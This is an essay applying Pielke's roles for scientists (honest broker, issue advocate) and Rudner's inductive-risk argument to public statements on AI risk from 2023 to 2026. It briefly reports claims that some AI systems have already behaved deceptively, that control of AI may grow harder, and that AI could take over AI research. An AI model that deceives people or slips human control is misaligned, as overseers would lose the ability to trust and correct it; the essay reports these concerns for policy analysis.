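# Scientists as honest brokers or issue advocates in statements about AI risk

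## Four roles for scientists in policy, and the question they raise about AI warnings

Since 2023, many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have signed public statements about the dangers of the technology they study or build. Researchers with exactly the same view of the danger may still sign different kinds of statement. One might sign a risk-only statement, which asserts a danger, such as that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but names no policy. Another might sign a policy demand, such as a call for governments to prohibit the development of advanced AI.

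Both signers risk their reputation for getting facts right, and both will look foolish if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The one who demands a prohibition risks more. A prohibition would burden some people, and expertise in machine learning does not settle whether that burden is justified. Opponents may decide that the signer is a campaigner and discount whatever that person publishes next. The researcher who only described the danger seems to escape this, but leaves out what a government most wants to know, which is what to do about it. The two claims to test are that signing a policy demand reduces a researcher's credibility, and that a statement confined to risk avoids that loss.

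Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who worked for years on climate policy at the University of Colorado. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he sorts scientists into four roles: the pure scientist, the science arbiter, the issue advocate and the honest broker of policy alternatives. In the opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke concedes that real conduct rarely fits one of these ideal types exactly, though any piece of advice comes nearer to one than to the others.

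### Two questions that generate the roles

Pielke derives the roles from a view of democracy and a view of science.

Pielke takes one view of democracy from James Madison, the fourth US president, who saw politics as a contest among factions, each pressing its own interest. Experts have the same standing as everybody else in this contest, and can either supply a faction with arguments or stay out. The rival view comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whose book *The Semisovereign People* (1960) starts from the premise that nobody knows enough to run a government. People can still govern themselves, just as they can buy cars without being engineers, because they can judge results and rely on others for what they do not know. Pielke (2025), in *The Dilemmas of Democracy*, quotes Schattschneider's description of democracy as "a form of collaboration of ignorant people and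 experts". The experts' job in this collaboration is to give the public choices it can understand. *Model 7*, a guide for Swiss researchers from naturalsciences.ch, calls Madison's view "interest group pluralism" and Schattschneider's "elite conflict".

The view of science concerns how knowledge reaches policy. Under the linear model, policy follows from the facts, so people who agree about the science should also agree about what to do. A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) explains that under the stakeholder model, the people who will use the knowledge have some say in producing it, and no one assumes that policy-relevant science is free of values.

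Pielke thinks the linear model is false, and his best evidence is a dispute over one book. In 2001 the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg published *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. Scientists attacked it in the press, apparently assuming that discrediting its facts would also discredit its politics. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) examines two topics on which both sides had discussed policy. They disagreed about the science of forests but agreed about what to do, whereas on climate they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. Two topics from one dispute are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the idea that agreement on facts is always necessary, or always sufficient, for agreement on action.

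Crossing the two views gives the four roles:

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison's democracy** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider's democracy** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Scientists do not always fit the roles in the table. Bienzeisler (2025), in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, surveyed 205 American and 174 German scientists about their part in disputes over COVID-19 policy and found four kinds of self-image: issue advocates, honest brokers, "moderate mainstreamers" and "issue advisors". The American issue advocates in particular wanted science to direct policy. This is the linear model, which the table does not assign to issue advocates.

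### One question from a legislator, and five replies

A legislator is considering a bill that would require companies to get a government licence to train AI models above a certain size, and asks scientists for help.

The pure scientist does not reply. This researcher may have published a paper on how models' abilities grow with the computing power used to train them, which the legislator is free to look up. Pielke doubts that such scientists really exist, except perhaps briefly, when a new graduate student finds funding for research driven only by curiosity. Other researchers' funders expect the work to be of some use.

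The science arbiter answers only questions of fact, and the legislator chooses them. The legislator might ask how well the computing power spent on training predicts whether a model can help someone write malicious software, or whether a company could get the same abilities from a smaller model. If asked whether the bill is a good one, the arbiter says that this is for the legislature to decide. Pielke (2015), in *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, gives the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration as a familiar example.

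An issue advocate tells the legislator to pass the bill or to vote it down, wishing to narrow the range of choice, often to a single option. The role is not tied to a political side. A researcher who argues that licences would entrench the largest companies is an advocate, and so is one who argues that they would prevent a disaster. Pielke (2015), in *Pielke's Perspective*, a collection of his columns, compares the advocate to a doctor who hands the parent of a feverish child a packet of medicine and says to give it.

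The honest broker lays out the legislator's choices, such as leaving the law alone, making companies notify the government before a large training run, requiring outside tests before a model's release, making developers liable for damage, or licensing or forbidding training above a threshold. For each, the broker explains what it would probably cost, which developers it would miss, and how serious the danger would have to be to justify it. Part of the broker's work is to add options the legislator may not have thought of. In the medical version, the doctor explains the possible treatments, including waiting, and what might result from each. Pielke also compares the honest broker to travel websites, which list many companies' offers, while an airline's site lists only its own.

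A single researcher can seldom do the honest broker's job well, because nobody knows everything relevant to a policy and everyone has leanings. Pielke therefore assigns brokering, and arbitration too, mainly to committees attached to bodies with some official standing. This matters for open letters because people sign them as individuals, and they are not usually choosing between advocacy and a balanced survey of the options.

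The role a scientist plays also depends more on the occasion than on the person. Pielke has publicly argued for a carbon tax and for reform of FIFA, football's governing body. In the same period, he helped a National Research Council committee whose task was arbitration and brokering.

In a fifth kind of reply, a scientist tells the legislator that, according to the science, nobody can safely train models of this size without a licence. A scientist on the other side might say that science has found no evidence of catastrophic risk and a licence is therefore premature. Each reply sounds like an arbiter's answer, but each also takes a position on the bill. No experiment has settled how much risk is tolerable or who should carry the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete.

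Pielke calls this stealth issue advocacy, an effort to reduce the scope of choice under the guise of purely scientific or technical advice. He credits the phrase to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and accuses even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, of the practice. Stealth advocacy can serve any cause. Adler (2007) points out in *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book, that some stealth advocates in climate politics overstate how certain the science is and others overstate how uncertain it is.

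### What is wrong with advocacy, and what is not

Pielke is more sympathetic to issue advocacy than critics of activist scientists suppose, though they often cite him as an ally. In 2015 he called it "a noble calling" and fundamental to a healthy democracy. Scientists are citizens and may join a cause like anyone else. In a 2022 newsletter series also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke was slightly less enthusiastic. He still described advocacy as fundamental to democracy and as the most common role, but said that scientists can do it well or badly and should think about the consequences before they start.

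Pielke's first complaint is that advocacy crowds out the other roles. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007), the book's closing chapter, describes the issue advocate as a threat to all of them, especially the honest broker. Pielke uses the history of the ozone layer to show what a society could lose. In the 1980s some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that destroy ozone, while others invented substitutes that helped persuade industry to accept regulation. Pielke suggests that if the inventors had joined the argument over regulation instead, it might have gone on for much longer. Nobody can check this counterfactual, but the mechanism is plausible enough, since a new option can end a deadlock that more advocates would only deepen.

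The other complaint is about stealth advocacy, in which scientists present their preferences as findings. The public may then come to dismiss scientific findings as opinion, so that even sound results have little influence in politics.

Pielke would classify the AI researcher who demanded a prohibition as an open issue advocate who has done nothing improper. The researcher who signed the risk-only statement is harder to classify. That researcher did not answer a legislator's question, as an arbiter would, or set out options, as a broker would, and went well beyond the pure scientist's role of publishing research. Pielke denies that there is a separate role for the "science communicator" who only wants to raise the quality of debate, and he thinks this role quickly leads to stealth advocacy.

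Pielke describes a lunch with members of the US National Academy of Sciences who wanted only to improve public understanding of their subject and to take no side. He wrote that on an issue that is already deeply political, somebody will use any expert's statement for advocacy, whatever the expert intended, and the result is stealth advocacy. If he is right, a statement that only describes the risks of AI could do more harm than an open demand once people are fighting over what to do about AI. But this is a conjecture about how audiences behave, which Pielke bases on his experience of such disputes, and he does not report any measurement of what audiences thought.

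He also sees a practical loss when scientists stop at the facts. His example is the IPCC's projection, current when he wrote in 2006, that the global average temperature would rise by between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100. Explaining where the range comes from is communication, but working out which policies it supports or rules out is a separate job, and if scientists decline to do it, policymakers go to advocates. The same would hold for an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, since a legislator who was told "ten per cent" still wouldn't know whether to vote for the licence.

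### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke (2007) argues that the role that suits an occasion depends on how far people agree about values and how uncertain the outcomes are. *Values*, another chapter of the book, explains this with a thought experiment. Fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is approaching and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. All of them want to live, but they don't know where the tornado is or how fast it is moving. A meteorologist who tells them has more or less settled the matter. Then the same fifty people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. No discovery about fetal development will bring the two sides together, and if a scientist offers one, the side that likes it will use it against the other.

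Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts. In tornado politics, people use information to weigh alternatives and want comprehensive analysis, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify decisions they have already made, and selective analysis suits them better. Pielke worries about scientists who treat abortion politics as if it were tornado politics, though he does not rank either kind above the other.

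In Pielke's view, when people share values and the uncertainty is manageable, a scientist should act as a science arbiter if there is a decision to inform and as a pure scientist if there is none. When values conflict or the science is in dispute, the scientist can act as an issue advocate to narrow the options or as an honest broker to widen them. Pielke thinks most political issues are of this second kind. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, suspects that Pielke nonetheless prefers brokering because an opponent can always accuse an advocate of politicising science.

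AI risk has features of both poles. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, and a researcher who believes one is close will see a warning about AI as a tornado siren. If the danger is near and well established, people need little more than the warning. But researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and licensing large models means weighing a possible disaster against medical advances, incomes and who controls the technology. Tech Brew (2025) reported a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers, in which 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are roughly equal and 9% that the risks are greater. The poll dates from the summer of 2024, before the arrival of models trained to reason at length, and someone can think the benefits are larger and still want a law about the risks. Still, the results make it hard to describe AI researchers as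 all wanting the same thing, as people in the path of a tornado do.

On balance, AI regulation looks closer to the abortion pole, though issues can move as knowledge grows, as American Scientist objected. Pielke recommends open advocacy or brokering for issues at that pole, so his test doesn't support the advice that AI researchers should describe the risk and say nothing about policy.

### Credibility, and who can lose it

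Credibility is how far an audience believes a source. It depends on the audience as much as on the source, so an honest expert may have little credibility and a charlatan may have a lot. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether the source knows the subject (competence), is honest about what it knows (integrity) and cares about the interests of people like them (goodwill). These judgments can change independently. For example, a reader who dislikes a call for prohibition may still believe that the signer understands neural networks but begin to doubt that the signer would report contrary evidence.

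A source can rate poorly on one component and still be believed. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), a review of Pielke's book, Bruce Smith recalled a 2003 conference where he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they would turn to most often for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They knew what a lobbyist wanted, and that one who gave them bad information would be ruined. Smith thinks policymakers assume everybody has an interest and don't mind. If so, the role a scientist adopts hardly matters to them. This may not hold for the public, because the staff directors deal with the same lobbyists year after year, whereas a newspaper reader encounters a signatory once. Still, their answer is a reason not to assume that an open advocate will automatically be disbelieved.

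A letter warning about AI may make people trust its signers less, either about AI or about everything. Readers who resent the letter may also come to distrust AI researchers in general, including the many who never signed it and may disagree with it. Their irritation could even lower trust in science as a whole, including in epidemiologists. Spillover is a change in trust that spreads from one scientist or institution to a field or to science at large.

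A loss to one of these does not imply a loss to the others. A signer could become better known, and better trusted among sympathisers, while the field comes to look partisan. Pielke's sharpest warning was about institutions. In June 2005, ahead of the G8 summit at Gleneagles, eleven national science academies sent world leaders a letter calling for specific action on climate change. In a column the following month, Pielke treated an individual's choice to advocate as a personal matter, but argued that academies were different because policymakers consult them in the belief that they will not shape science to fit an agenda. An academy that campaigns therefore puts its stature, legitimacy and public funding at risk, he argued. He also asked to whom a publicly funded academy answers when it takes a political position. These concerns do not automatically apply to a researcher who signs a letter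 in a private capacity.

People who object to advocacy by scientists tend to combine the empirical question of whether it lowers trust with the ethical question of whether a scientist who makes a policy demand misuses the authority of science. Pielke quotes Thomas Mills, who held that nobody can credibly provide scientific information and advocate a position at the same time, which is a prediction about audiences. Mills also made a moral charge, that the attempt is at worst "an unethical misrepresentation of personal values as if they were science information".

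Alvarez's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* recounts how climate scientists have argued on both levels. Tamsin Edwards wrote that advocacy by climate scientists had damaged trust in the science, which a survey could in principle confirm or refute. A survey could also test Gavin Schmidt's opposite prediction, that if scientists keep quiet about their values, people will invent some for them. Susan Solomon, who co-chaired work on the IPCC's 2007 report, refused to say what governments should do because she considered that society's choice, a view no survey could show to be mistaken.

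Whether a scientist has acted wrongly is a separate question from whether the scientist loses trust. A stealth advocate who is never caught has misused the authority of science but loses no trust. If an honest broker's report annoys both parties, the broker may lose a good deal of trust without having done anything wrong.

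## What AI risk statements describe and what they demand

Signers of public statements about AI risk have asked for very different things, and some have asked for almost nothing, though news reports tend to treat every such statement as a warning. Six texts published between March 2023 and September 2026 drew signatures from many of the field's best-known researchers.

### Six texts in three and a half years

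The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the earliest of these statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter and dated 22 March 2023. The letter's signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks, audits, legal liability, public money for safety research and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a ban on all AI research or on using systems already on the market.

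In the pause letter, the signers made some plainly factual claims, such as that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They raised other dangers only as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Readers cannot check such questions as they would a factual claim, though the answer the signers had in mind is obvious. The signers also made judgements about politics and the burden of proof, writing that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions and that new systems should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

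On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Fortune (2023) noted that it was signed by many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The organisers kept the statement to 22 words to avoid disagreement among signatories, according to the news report *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*.

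On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have since signed. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The campaigners' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders* (2025), describes these as "do-not-cross" limits. The campaigners gave examples, such as forbidding AI systems to launch nuclear weapons or to pass themselves off as human, but left the choice of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats.

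The Future of Life Institute then published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities among the first signers, and the total later passed 71,000. The statement concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signers want governments to prohibit developing such AI until two conditions hold.

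In 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July with the signatures of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, and the number later rose to 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the most advanced AI development. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

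Two months later, on 28 September, more than twenty researchers published a paper on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* sets out three priorities for policymakers in its summary: find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain the process, and prepare society for the effects.

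### Claims, judgements and demands

The legislator's six options from the earlier example, which range from leaving the law alone to forbidding training above a threshold, allow a rough comparison of the demands. In the table, an option counts as ruled out if adopting it, and nothing stricter, would not meet what the signers ask for.

| Text | Factual claims | Judgements of importance | Demands | Options ruled out, of six | Nearest role |
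|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, 22 March 2023 | Laboratories are racing to build systems nobody can reliably control | The risks are profound; company leaders should not decide alone | A six-month pause, a moratorium if necessary, and seven governance measures | Five, for at least six months | Issue advocate |
| Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety, 30 May 2023 | AI carries some risk of extinction (implied) | The risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war | Make it a global priority; no policy named | None | No good fit |
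| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 22 September 2025 | Some systems have already behaved deceptively; many experts expect control to get harder | Some risks are unacceptable to everyone | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | Three | Issue advocate |
| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute, 22 October 2025 | Companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade; this has raised concerns | Safety and public consent matter more than speed | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | Five, or four on a looser reading; for superintelligence only | Issue advocate |
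| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Companies may be close to automating AI research; the world lacks tools to slow it | The world may need the option to buy time | US support for an effort to build the tools | None | Issue advocate for a wider choice |
| Intelligence explosion paper, GovAI, 28 September 2026 | AI does a growing share of AI research; progress could accelerate sharply | This could be the most consequential technology in history | Three priorities, with possible measures under each | One | Between issue advocate and honest broker |

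These counts involve some judgement. The call for red lines rules out leaving the law alone, requiring notice and imposing liability, because none of these forbids anything, whereas tests, licences and bans could all enforce a red line. *Pacing the Frontier* rules out nothing on the list, since a government could fund the work its signers want without changing the law. The intelligence explosion paper does call for changes. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, its suggestions include safety requirements and mandatory incident reporting.

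The counts also do not measure how heavy a burden would be. The pause would have bound a few companies for six months. The prohibition has no end date, but it covers a kind of system that did not exist when people signed.

The intelligence explosion paper comes closest to being an honest broker. Under its second priority alone, the summary includes a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, isolated computer networks for AI research, international agreements to slow progress and the means to verify them. But an honest broker would also present the case for leaving the companies alone and estimate the cost of each measure. The summary does neither, and it lists what policymakers "should urgently prioritize".

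### "Should be a global priority"

None of the six texts is purely descriptive, although the one-sentence statement is often treated as if it were. Its signers named no law, treaty or company, but they did say what should be done. They wrote that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

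The sentence presupposes one factual claim, that AI carries some risk of extinction, and makes no others. It gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two can both sign. The rest of the sentence is about importance. Money and attention spent on one priority are not available for another, and no result in machine learning could show that AI deserves them more than malaria does.

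The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is also a judgement of importance. Governments already accept responsibility for both, and maintain treaties, inspectors and stockpiles. A reader who agrees that AI belongs in the same class will find it hard to argue that governments should ignore it. The word "alongside" is somewhat ambiguous, since it could mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, or only that it belongs somewhere on the same list.

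The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped its statement would "open up discussion" and create common knowledge, so that experts who took these risks seriously would know that others did too. A purely descriptive statement could instead have given the signers' estimate of the probability of extinction by some date, with their reasons. The list of names is still descriptive in one respect, since it shows that these people were willing to endorse the sentence. In a later newsletter, the Center for AI Safety contrasted its aim of establishing a consensus about risk with the pause letter's call for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

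The sentence still counts as a risk-only statement, but its signers do not fit any of Pielke's roles well. They were advocates of a sort because they argued for a ranking, but they did not argue for any policy.

Stealth advocacy requires a policy to hide, and the signers as a group didn't have one. Two months earlier, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had signed a letter calling for a pause, and Altman had criticised it. Any of them may have privately hoped that the sentence would help a favoured cause, but a legislator could not have worked out which cause from reading it.

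### A prohibition with two conditions

The superintelligence statement combines a severe demand with very modest claims about the danger. In an introductory paragraph, the signers assert that AI tools may bring great benefits and that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. They then report that this "has raised concerns", from economic obsolescence to extinction, without endorsing any of them. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely, but wanted the public to be consulted first, could sign without misstating their beliefs. Signing a policy demand can therefore commit a researcher to less about the science than signing a statement that only describes risk.

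The signers would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The second condition is democratic, so a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain forbidden if the public did not want it. The signers thus reject the linear model, in which agreement on the science settles what to do.

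The text does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, how much buy-in is enough, or how to measure it. The institute did publish a poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation.

Russell signed the statement, but the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, the signers merely propose adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. This reading has some merit, since a drug company may not sell a medicine until regulators accept that it is safe, and people don't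 usually call that a ban on medicines. The statement also does not restrict ordinary AI.

The statement's plain wording nonetheless contradicts Russell. The signers "call for a prohibition", and in the same announcement Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it". Journalists, including Nolan (2025) in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, also reported it as a call for a ban.

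The comparison with medicines is also flawed, because a drug company can develop and test a drug before regulators approve it, whereas the signers want to forbid development itself. Russell's summary leaves out the second condition, public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. The text is best read as an indefinite prohibition that could be lifted once both conditions are met. Even if Russell is right that it amounts to a very demanding licence, it is still a policy demand, and a person who signs it is an issue advocate.

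Some supporters doubted that the superintelligence statement was a policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, placed it between the two statements of 2023, because it went further than naming a priority but didn't call for a pause at the time. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who signed it as common sense and said that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Tegmark pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of demanding something before working out the details, but the statement is still a demand, and campaigners against child labour were already advocates before anybody drafted a bill.

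Mowshowitz also argued that the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for several years if its critics were right that superintelligence was not close. That reassurance has since weakened, because by September 2026 some experts thought companies could fully automate AI research within the next few years, according to the GovAI summary.

### Who signed what

Bengio and Russell signed all four texts of 2023 and 2025, and Hinton signed all but the pause letter. All three have therefore signed both a risk-only statement and explicit policy demands, as one would expect if a scientist's role depends on the occasion.

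Bengio's position is more delicate than the others'. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists him as chair of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert assessment for governments, and also lists the report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann. Pielke worried more about advocacy by institutions than by individuals. Such a title next to a signature may lead readers to connect the institution with the demand, even if the institution has not endorsed it. The intelligence explosion paper was written in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

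Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 but not the 2025 call for a prohibition. The 2023 statement committed their companies to nothing, whereas the prohibition would have stopped them from building what some of them had set out to build. This difference alone does not show that executives who describe a danger will never accept a limit.

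Events in 2026 count against that conclusion. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three men had publicly supported regulation, and Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* later that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. According to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

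Pielke designed the roles for scientists, and executives don't fit them well. The Center for AI Safety lists Hassabis and Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", but all three run companies that any AI policy would affect, so in Madison's terms they lead factions. Signing a statement may affect their credibility differently than it affects that of a professor who signs the same text.

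### Applying Pielke's test

The case for comparing AI risk to Pielke's tornado is stronger than it may first appear, since everyone opposes extinction. The organisers of the red lines call described their proposal as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. They noted that the United States and China already agree that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

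People also change their minds about AI when they see new evidence, which is less common with abortion. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, commented under *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" to him, even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do.

But nobody can yet locate an intelligence explosion the way a meteorologist can locate a tornado. Olson reported that the paper's authors consider one far from certain, because limits on computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Pielke's tornado politics requires manageable uncertainty as well as shared values, and here the uncertainty is not manageable.

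Three disagreements make AI look more like abortion. People differ about the probability of disaster, although better evidence could narrow this gap. They also differ about how much benefit to give up. The intelligence explosion paper said that automated research could bring medical cures forward by years, so some people who are ill now might die because of a delay. And they disagree about who should decide, which no measurement of an AI system could settle. The pause letter objected to leaving the decision to company leaders, the prohibition statement called for public consent, and the employees turned to the US government. Dean Ball, a critic of the prohibition whom Mowshowitz quotes, feared that any global body able to enforce it would hold essentially unchecked power.

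The companies' own proposals show that people who agree AI needs rules can still disagree widely about what those rules should be. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia defended open models, which anyone can download, as a help to cybersecurity.

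Researchers are not unanimous either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is striking support for a policy demand, but it is less than in the tornado example, where nearly everyone in the auditorium would vote to go to the basement.

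Each reading is right about a different question. Whether extinction is worth preventing is a matter of tornado politics, which helps explain why the one-sentence statement of 2023 could unite people who had just quarrelled over a pause. Whether to prevent it with a prohibition is much closer to abortion politics. *Pacing the Frontier* avoided part of that dispute by asking for the means to slow down and leaving the decision to use them for later. Some of its supporters had already made that decision, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a comment under the statement that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

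## Whether a warning about risk can be free of value judgements

The one-sentence statement on AI risk from 2023 contains a value judgement, because it ranks preventing extinction from AI among the world's priorities. Without the ranking, it would claim only that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether even that claim can be free of moral and political values. If it can, researchers could warn the public without taking on an advocate's responsibilities. Otherwise, researchers who only describe a danger are also making value judgements, which is part of what critics object to in those who sign demands.

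### Weber and the value-free ideal

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported. Its defenders accept that values influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers, as Boulicault and Schroeder (2019) explain in *Public Trust in Science*. A researcher may study deception by AI models out of fear, and a government may restrict a model because of the findings. But under this ideal, neither the fear nor the hope of a restriction should affect the researcher's judgement of whether the model deceives.

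In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber treated stating facts and saying how people should act as entirely different problems. A doctor can learn from medicine how to keep a dying patient alive, but not whether the patient's life is worth living. In Weber's view, scientists can still help with practical choices by working out the means to an end that somebody else has chosen.

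Weber said that taking a stand openly at a political meeting is "one's damned duty", but he objected to politics in the lecture room, where students had to attend for the sake of their careers and could not answer back. He said anyone who wanted to preach should do it in the streets, where others could criticise. He also thought letting "the facts speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to press a political position on students, an early description of what Pielke would call stealth issue advocacy. An open letter is much closer to the street than to the lecture room, so Weber's argument gives little support to critics who want researchers not to sign one.

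Later philosophers defended a narrower ideal. They separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them, and tried to keep values out of the second. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas connects this narrower ideal with a wish to hold science above the "brutal cultural differences" of the 1930s and 1940s.

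### Rudner and the cost of a mistake

The best-known attack on the ideal of value-free science is *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the American philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner did not rely on the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have biases. A defender of the ideal can reply that scientists choose a topic before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to keep bias out.

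Rudner thought that no scientist could avoid deciding whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, since evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

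Rudner also mentioned the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Before the first test, its scientists had to accept that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know what probability they had demanded, why they thought it was high enough, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the question in this form.

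His argument applies directly to warnings, and arithmetic makes it more exact. Suppose a scientist puts the probability of a danger at p. A false alarm causes a loss F, which might include wasted money, delayed research and a public less willing to listen next time. Silence about a real danger causes a loss M. The expected loss from warning is (1 − p) × F, and the expected loss from silence is p × M. Warning is the better choice when its expected loss is lower, which happens when p is greater than F/(F + M).

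Two scientists both think p is 5% and both set F at 1, but they disagree about M:

| | Threshold for warning | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First scientist, M = 9** | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Stay silent |
| **Second scientist, M = 99** | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Warn |

Two scientists may have read the same papers and agree about every technical question, but still act differently because one thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad. No experiment on an AI system could show which of them is right.

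The formula holds only if a warning always prevents the harm. If warnings work only one time in ten, the second scientist can expect to save 9.9 rather than 99 by speaking up about a real danger, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Someone who considers extinction vastly worse than a false alarm might then keep quiet about a 5% risk only because they doubt that anyone would listen.

Readers can have good reason to discount a warning even from someone they regard as more expert. In an example from Boulicault and Schroeder, a scientist who is 90% sure that an insecticide is killing off wild bees announces that it is, treating 90% as enough because losing the bees would be a catastrophe. A reader who worries more about poor harvests wants near-certainty, and so can fully respect the scientist's knowledge and still not believe the announcement. By the same reasoning, a statement that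 only warns of AI risk could lose its signers some trust even though they demanded nothing. This shows only that such a reaction would be reasonable, and how many readers react that way is an empirical question.

Some philosophers would solve the problem by taking the choice of threshold away from individual scientists. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that science can be trustworthy if all scientists use the same thresholds, even if those thresholds depend on values. Boulicault and Schroeder compare two versions of this idea. Stephen John wants scientists to make public claims only when the evidence would satisfy nearly everybody, whereas Schroeder wants them to use values with democratic backing. AI researchers have not agreed on either convention for public warnings. Each person who signs a letter applies their own threshold, and readers cannot identify it from the signature.

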